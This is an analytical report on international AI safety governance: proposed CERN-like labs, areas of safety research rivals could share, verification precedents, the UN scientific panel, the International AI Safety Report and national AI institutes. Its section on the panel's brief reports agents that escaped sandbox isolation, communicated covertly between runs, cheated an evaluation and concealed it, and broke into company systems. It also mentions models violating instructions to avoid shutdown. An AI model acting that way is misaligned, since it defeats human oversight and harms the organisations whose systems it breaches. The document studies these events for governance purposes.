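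### The European Commission's pledge

Europe has come closest to officially adopting the CERN label. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* recounts that in 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. By late 2026 the pledge had led to several programmes but no single laboratory.

The Commission first applied the CERN comparison to InvestAI, an investment plan announced in February 2025 that includes €20 billion for very large computing centres. It launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. RAISE coordinates money, computing, data and training for scientists who study AI or use it in other fields. It works through existing institutions, so it is closer to the bottom-up alternative than to CERN.

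An opinion article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, complains that these initiatives fall far short of the original, which rests on a binding treaty. The description is accurate, but a network may suit Europe's scattered researchers better than a treaty that takes years to negotiate. For safety research, the more serious shortcoming is the initiatives' purpose. InvestAI's €20 billion is not far below the cost of the European blueprint, but it would buy computing for companies and scientists who will mostly use it to build and apply AI.

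## Expert views on which safety research rival states could share

Most of the proposed institutions would begin with allies. But the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each has reason to worry about the other's mistakes. Experts have therefore tried to identify safety research that rival states could share without giving up an advantage.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. States cannot deal with some risks alone, such as cross-border crime. A leading state may gain by giving away a safety device, as the United States did with permissive action links for nuclear weapons. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one state wants to pay. Rivals may also want to reduce uncertainty about each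 other's actions, so that neither overreacts. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty.

Governments also have fears about sharing safety research. It could speed up AI development everywhere, or help the rival more, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to an army. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers who estimate how much damage a model could do to a country's digital infrastructure need to know where that infrastructure is weak. A partner could also sabotage or misuse shared equipment. And in some models of technology races, safer technology encourages rivals to take more risks.

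Simple devices are easier to share than complex ones. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Engineers could explain early permissive action links without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation, and each side had to trust the other with sensitive information. Many AI safety methods probably resemble the complex technologies, because engineers have to adapt them to a particular model.

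### Four research areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas against these fears: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its equipment, such as how much computing a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, for example on what counts as an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computing and software for safety experiments. The table shows how risky Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation in each area.

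| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluation** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

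Evaluation methods are hard to share safely because techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also show a rival how to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also contain specialist knowledge that governments guard. Rivals could more safely share tests for false or biased answers.

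Verification has fewer such problems because the parties can restrict a check to facts they have agreed to declare. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also notice how its owner protects it, and a state that helps design a checking device could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

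These ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, not survey or experimental results. All of them gave affiliations in Western countries, so the paper is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would consider safe to share. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area for future work. Protocols score well largely because they record what everyone already knows, so writing them produces little new knowledge. Verification is the stronger candidate for joint research because a state has little reason to trust an instrument that its rival designed alone. Working together gives both sides an instrument they can trust, which neither could produce alone.

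### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once worked together to test methods of measuring each other's nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismometers, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits shock waves better than the ground in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

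The American government preferred CORRTEX, a more direct method than seismometers, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Soviet officials favoured seismometers because they did not bring foreign technicians so close to a weapon.

The two governments agreed to try both methods. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Distant seismic stations recorded both explosions, so each side could compare those readings with measurements taken beside the bomb.

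This experience built confidence in verification and helped negotiators write detailed rules. A protocol signed in 1990 let each side send a team to measure any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and both countries then ratified the treaty. The treaty came into force seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so the Americans never used their new right to measure a Soviet explosion.

Scientists outside government had helped prepare the way. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet site. The project showed that foreign scientists could work there, before the governments had agreed on anything similar.

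In an AI version, each country could carry out a training run of a declared size while visitors estimated how much computing it used. If the estimates were accurate, negotiators would know that inspectors could check a limit on training runs. But companies own many of the data centres, whereas in 1988 governments owned the bombs and the test sites. The nuclear negotiators also had one number to measure and a limit agreed 14 years earlier. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI training, and the computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

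Verification research can be worthwhile even for a state that intends to win the race. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of human-level AI, probably to reach it before its adversaries. She recommends that such a project develop ways to verify international limits and work with other countries on the standards. If the project's leaders then found they could not build the system safely, they would have a better chance of negotiating a halt.

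### What joint statements and surveys show

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as government officials. A committee of eight experts first wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds.

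The resulting agenda has three parts. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth part on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It argues that competitors can often share safety research with little or no disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information.

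Both Singapore documents list some risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, yet they cite Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluation one of the harder areas for rival states to cooperate on. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Singapore documents include only certain evaluations and cover rival companies as well as rival states. Two companies in the same country can share a test for biological weapons knowledge under their government's supervision, but the United States and China would find that much harder.

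The Singapore process shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on a broad agenda, but not how strongly they support each item or what they would give up for it. The organisers aimed to record points of broad agreement, which favours items that few people object to. People who think any cooperation with a rival is too dangerous are also less likely to attend. Contributors to the 2025 document spoke as individuals, so a company employee's name on the list does not commit the company to sharing anything.

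The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a smaller group of senior Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists in Beijing recommended red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for emergency planning and independent research on verification.

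These endorsements are not independent of each other. Bengio co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues and sat on the committees behind both Singapore documents. Siddiqui, the paper's joint lead author, worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. Counting each document as a separate endorsement of verification research would count some people several times.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, covered 105 areas of technical research. The researchers invited 515 specialists to rate the areas, most of whom had written papers cited as examples of them. Only 53 responded. Respondents rated importance from 1 to 5, according to whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of harm that killed more than 100 people or cost over $10 billion. They rated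 tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings.

The five highest-scoring areas were forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, testing whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction, testing for deception and related abilities, monitoring AI agents, and testing for hacking skills. Their exact order means little, because the top area's score of 21.25 relied on importance ratings from only three people, who all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4, below the other four. Respondents also rated areas in which they had expertise, and people tend to think their own field matters.

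Two of the survey's top five areas, tests for weapons knowledge and for hacking, are among those that Bucknall and colleagues consider hardest for rivals to share, though the survey itself did not ask about sharing. A fund that wanted the most useful research might therefore choose different projects from one that wanted to bring rivals together. Computer security offers more overlap between the two goals. Respondents considered several security problems very important but too large for $10 million, such as protecting computing hardware while it processes secret data. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret, much as countries already do with encryption.

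Governments may also have different priorities from specialists. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions before one international meeting. Most groups ranked safety first, and governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first.

### From talks to shared research

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies ask for research on tools to pace AI development. These tools would have to include ways to verify a slowdown, because a government will hesitate to slow its companies if it cannot tell whether its rival has slowed too. The employees know the systems well and may risk their careers by signing, so their signatures are good evidence of concern inside the companies. But they cannot commit their employers or their governments.

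Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between pursuing the same goal separately and working on it together. The American and Chinese governments have so far announced plans mainly for the first kind of cooperation. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026.

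Later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* summarises China's account, which also mentions a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose.

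Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said later talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said work on the dialogue had begun and he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state news agency Sputnik). An exchange of general procedures would fall in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest, but it would become much more sensitive if either side handed over its actual tests for weapons knowledge.

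Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but no technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

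A channel for reporting incidents could still help researchers if the governments agreed on common definitions and kept comparable records. It would not give either country's scientists access to the other's models, and the governments might keep the reports secret.

Academics have gone further, though sometimes less far than a report's joint leadership suggests. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), proposes a global system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference organisation, and the Chinese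 government also wants the UN to have the central role. The report is therefore better evidence that Chinese and Western academics will work together than that they share a position. It is a policy proposal and contains no joint technical experiment.

Joint technical research already takes place in universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their safety papers have no foreign co-author. These researchers can work together without a treaty, but they cannot give each other access to companies' unreleased models.

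## Expert panels on AI in operation

Governments have set up two panels to assess AI safety research, but they have not yet built a shared laboratory to conduct it. The International AI Safety Report began in 2023 with British backing, and the United Nations appointed its own scientific panel in February 2026. The founders of both panels drew on the IPCC's example but left out its line-by-line approval by governments.

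### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. They agreed to support an assessment of research on the most advanced AI systems. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the assessment and provided a secretariat, which now works within the AI Security Institute.

A team of writers, mostly from universities and non-profits, drafts the report. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations comment on the drafts, and so do outside reviewers, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so advisers can argue for changes but cannot veto a sentence.

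When experts disagree, the text describes the disagreement. The 2025 edition, for example, reported broad agreement that existing systems could not escape human control, but very different views on how likely a loss of control was within the next several years. This is more honest than a negotiated compromise. But the text does not give the number of experts who hold each view, so a minister cannot tell an even split from a few dissenters.

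An interim report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. A year proved too long to wait between editions, so the team published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on AI capabilities and one on safeguards. In Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a moderator asks Bengio what changed between the two full editions, and he points to the rapid rise of AI agents that can work on their own for long periods.

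The report depends heavily on one country's money and goodwill. It also lacks the support of the United States, the most important AI power, which backed the first full edition but not the second.

### How the UN panel began

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes the negotiations, in which he represented 134 developing countries. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from UN agencies that compete for mandates and donations. They therefore limited the UN's role to administrative and logistical support.

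More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve for three years. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

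The General Assembly approved the list of members for the UN's AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, voted against it, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Secretary-General Guterres called the list's adoption a "foundational step", according to Euronews (2026). The panel started work despite the American objections. Two American scientists serve on it, because members do not represent their governments.

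In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sets out its rules on independence. Members have the status of UN "experts on mission" and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel also thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy.

Critics say the UN panel needs more than a promise to guard against conflicts of interest. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two employees of such companies, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts, and for not explaining how it manages members'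 interests or decides what to write when they disagree. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such ties are not evidence that anyone changed a finding, but published declarations of interest would let outsiders judge. The IPCC took more than twenty years to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, and the UN panel could have learned from that. In June, the EU asked the panel how it handled conflicts in practice.

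### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records Bengio explaining the process to the General Assembly. Members chose among seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read every other group's drafts and attend its meetings. They met in person once, in Madrid in April. Afterwards, a small group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent editorial decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

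The report's main finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The report covers benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and harms, including deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' false beliefs. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to help.

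The report finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do their own assessments of frontier models.

The panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Ressa told the General Assembly that a text which 40 people must agree on moves towards the centre, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This warning is useful, but readers still have to guess how much further the members' concerns go. By its own account, the report reflects only broad agreement, and members are not expected to endorse every point, so a dissenting member's view can be left out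 entirely. The International AI Safety Report is more informative in this respect.

Some of the disagreement was about which risks mattered. A May 2026 document from The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, attributes to Bengio an account in which most members worried more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power than about dangers they considered hypothetical. In that account, Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not that it could plausibly lead to a loss of control. The published summary went further, warning that poor risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Still, these warnings take up a few paragraphs of a document that also covers farming, schools and cultural diversity.

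Other critics thought the panel too timid about power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* accepts the panel's account of concentration but criticises its support for a global AI fund. A country could use such a fund to build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

### Ten weeks from incident to brief

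The panel can publish "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. The first brief was about a serious incident at OpenAI and is the best test so far of how fast an expert panel on AI can work.

The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what AI agents did between May and July 2026 while OpenAI was training and testing them on hacking tasks, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

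Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. The panel released its brief on 21 September, 67 days after the first disclosure and 26 days after METR's report. By comparison, the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took two and a half years.

The panel was this fast partly because it did less checking. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The subject was also much narrower than global warming. Still, the panel had agreed on a text about loss of control by September, when it had existed for seven months, even though its members had been reluctant to discuss the subject in the spring.

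Panel members relied on second-hand evidence: the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. They had no power to demand OpenAI's records or question its engineers, so they would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had disclosed less.

The brief distinguishes failures caused by missing knowledge or random mistakes, which usually decrease as a system becomes more capable, from failures in which a system pursues a goal its users did not intend. The second kind may get worse with capability, because the system becomes better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does. The panel puts the incident in this second category. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response all failed at once.

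In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel describes neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It is more worried that today's training can give agents their own goals, and that they may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Stopping these agents therefore does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

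The panel's cybersecurity lesson is hard to dispute, but its claim about goals requires more interpretation. Agents may cheat because training rewarded high scores, which are an imperfect measure of what the developer wanted. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Whether this counts as having goals of their own depends partly on how "goals" is defined. The practical question is whether better isolation would be enough or developers must also change how they train models, and one incident cannot settle that. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

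The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but makes no recommendations and leaves governments to choose among them. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This may be its most useful point for safety research, because it gives governments a reason to pool incident records even if they will not pool anything else.

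### How the two panels compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members |
| Who controls the text | The chair and writers | The members |
| Breadth | Risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Speed | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Yearly, with briefs as needed |
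| Company evidence | Published material; company staff review drafts | Published material; some members work for companies |
| Main audience | International AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

Both panels are well protected from governments that want to soften the wording of their reports. The UN panel's findings do not need UN approval, and its report states that members had full discretion over the content. The panels' weaknesses are that the International AI Safety Report relies on one host government and the UN panel has yet to show how it manages influence from donors and members' employers.

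However, Bengio leads both panels, so they are not independent of each other. The UN's list of *Panel Members* also names him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI systems. His views on catastrophic risk are well known, and when the two reports agree on that subject, the second does not fully count as separate confirmation of the first.

Neither panel can make a company hand over evidence. A 2024 article on the OECD's AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, explains why this limit matters more for AI than for climate. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while universities produced 15. By 2022, more than 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, so expertise was moving there along with the data. Company staff who review drafts can correct mistakes, but they can also leave things out. An employee on the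 UN panel may know something important that she is not free to share with the other members.

It is harder to say whether either panel has changed a government's decision. Ministers received the first full International AI Safety Report just before the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement and much of the discussion was about investment. The report was more useful to researchers, who drew on it for the Singapore Consensus. The UN panel's report went to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not make rules.

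The September brief had a more promising reception. Guterres endorsed it and encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The Hugging Face incident probably alarmed both the panel and these countries, since the brief can hardly have caused a declaration that appeared at the same time.

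### One body or several

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It appeared in August 2024, before either panel had published a full report, and argued that no single body could do everything. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. Covering more subjects interests more governments but makes a report less coherent. Requiring peer-reviewed research improves rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

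They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments deeply involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council as a permanent host for the second report. They advised against a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN, because it might dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win the political support that government involvement brings.

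The UN chose something close to the option they advised against. There are now two yearly reports led by scientists, which differ mostly in breadth. Bengio's reported account of the spring gives some support to the warning about dilution, but the September brief, which covered one advanced risk in depth, is evidence against it. The International AI Safety Report still has its British secretariat and has not moved to an international host.

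The other half of the warning concerned political support, and Oweke distinguishes between a panel's credibility and its legitimacy. Scientists give a panel credibility through rigorous methods and freedom from political pressure. Governments give it legitimacy when they see it as representative and responsive to their priorities. Too much government involvement damages credibility, and too little can make the findings irrelevant to policy. The UN panel has members from every region, but no government has had to approve any of its text. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore ignore it with few consequences.

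Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. A similar arrangement could let governments record objections without letting them delete findings or delay the report. They would not feel bound by the text the way IPCC delegates sometimes do, but they would at least have to read it closely enough to object.

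Oweke is more worried about procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules, but the resolution that created the UN panel gives little guidance on how the panel should set its own. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write rules on evidence, review and conflicts of interest while producing reports. He thinks the choices they make before the first full annual report will determine the panel's authority. He has a stake in this argument because he used to negotiate for countries that wanted more government guidance. But Tech Policy Press makes much the same complaint out of concern for independence, so people can share it without wanting governments in charge.

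Having two panels means that one could continue if Britain lost interest in the International AI Safety Report or donors abandoned the UN panel. But both draw on the same small group of specialists. The panels could reduce the burden by sharing advisers and staff, as Pouget and colleagues suggested, while keeping their judgements separate.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the hosts called the summit partly because AI models had been breaking into other organisations' systems. He adds that risks also arise far from the leading laboratories, wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards.

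Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The call issued at the close was more modest, asking states to begin discussions on such a framework, dpa-AFX reports. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). The hosts had not planned a negotiated outcome.

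WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, lists the more specific requests: comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries to test AI systems in local conditions. Helping countries run these tests is a large task. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

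The UN panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, and the organisers expected some of its members to take part. None of the requests gives it a formal task, but several suit its mandate. It could compare methods of assessment, propose common definitions and look for patterns in incident reports, if governments or companies supplied them. Its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres proposed. Governments that wanted to draft a framework could start from that report.

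The panel may only assess existing research and cannot prescribe policy. Independent overseers would have to examine companies' systems and judge whether they met a standard. The panel's 40 part-time members could not do this work without a new mandate, a permanent technical staff and a right of access to the models.

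## Government AI institutes, joint testing and access to models

Several governments have AI safety institutes that already employ the kind of technical staff the UN panel lacks. But neither the British nor the American institute has a legal right to examine a model, and in September 2026 the US government asked two American companies to stop showing new models to the British institute.

### The British and American institutes

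Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It is a directorate inside a ministry, so ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in a speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and said its scientists would not look into bias or freedom of speech. The trade publication Capacity reports that the government has since merged the institute's parent ministry into the business department.

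AISI tests whether models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and studies how AI might escape human control. Under voluntary agreements, developers provide models to AISI before release. If testers find a way past a safeguard, the developer can fix the safeguard before customers get the model.

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST says the institute's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for dangers to national security, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic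 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). These agreements are not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026 (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House hearing at which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre needed more money to recruit experts. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the work needs closer to $100 million.

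The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ partly because Transformer counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan as American funding. This brings the American total to $15 million and implies a little under $90 million for AISI, close to the figure implied by the Associated Press.

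In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than a year's funding on either estimate, but the article does not say how many years the money covers. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

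OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found, according to Transformer. Funding explains only part of this difference. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre may therefore have found weaknesses that only the government and the companies know about. NIST has, however, listed a guidance paper on handling incidents during training under the centre's new name.

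### The international network

In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names.

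The network is a forum for shared projects. Members contribute their own staff, and its guidance does not bind them. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul, mentions no common budget. It announces the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model's best performance and how to record a test so that others can compare results. Members have also published their own advice. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to explain their aims and methods as openly as they can while withholding working jailbreaks and questions about weapons. The French institute advises evaluators with little time to ask first what decision the result could change, and to start with quick tests.

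### What the joint tests found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test, led by Singapore, of whether models' safeguards hold outside English. The institutes wrote 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and translated all or some of them into nine languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. They gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the language then graded them again.

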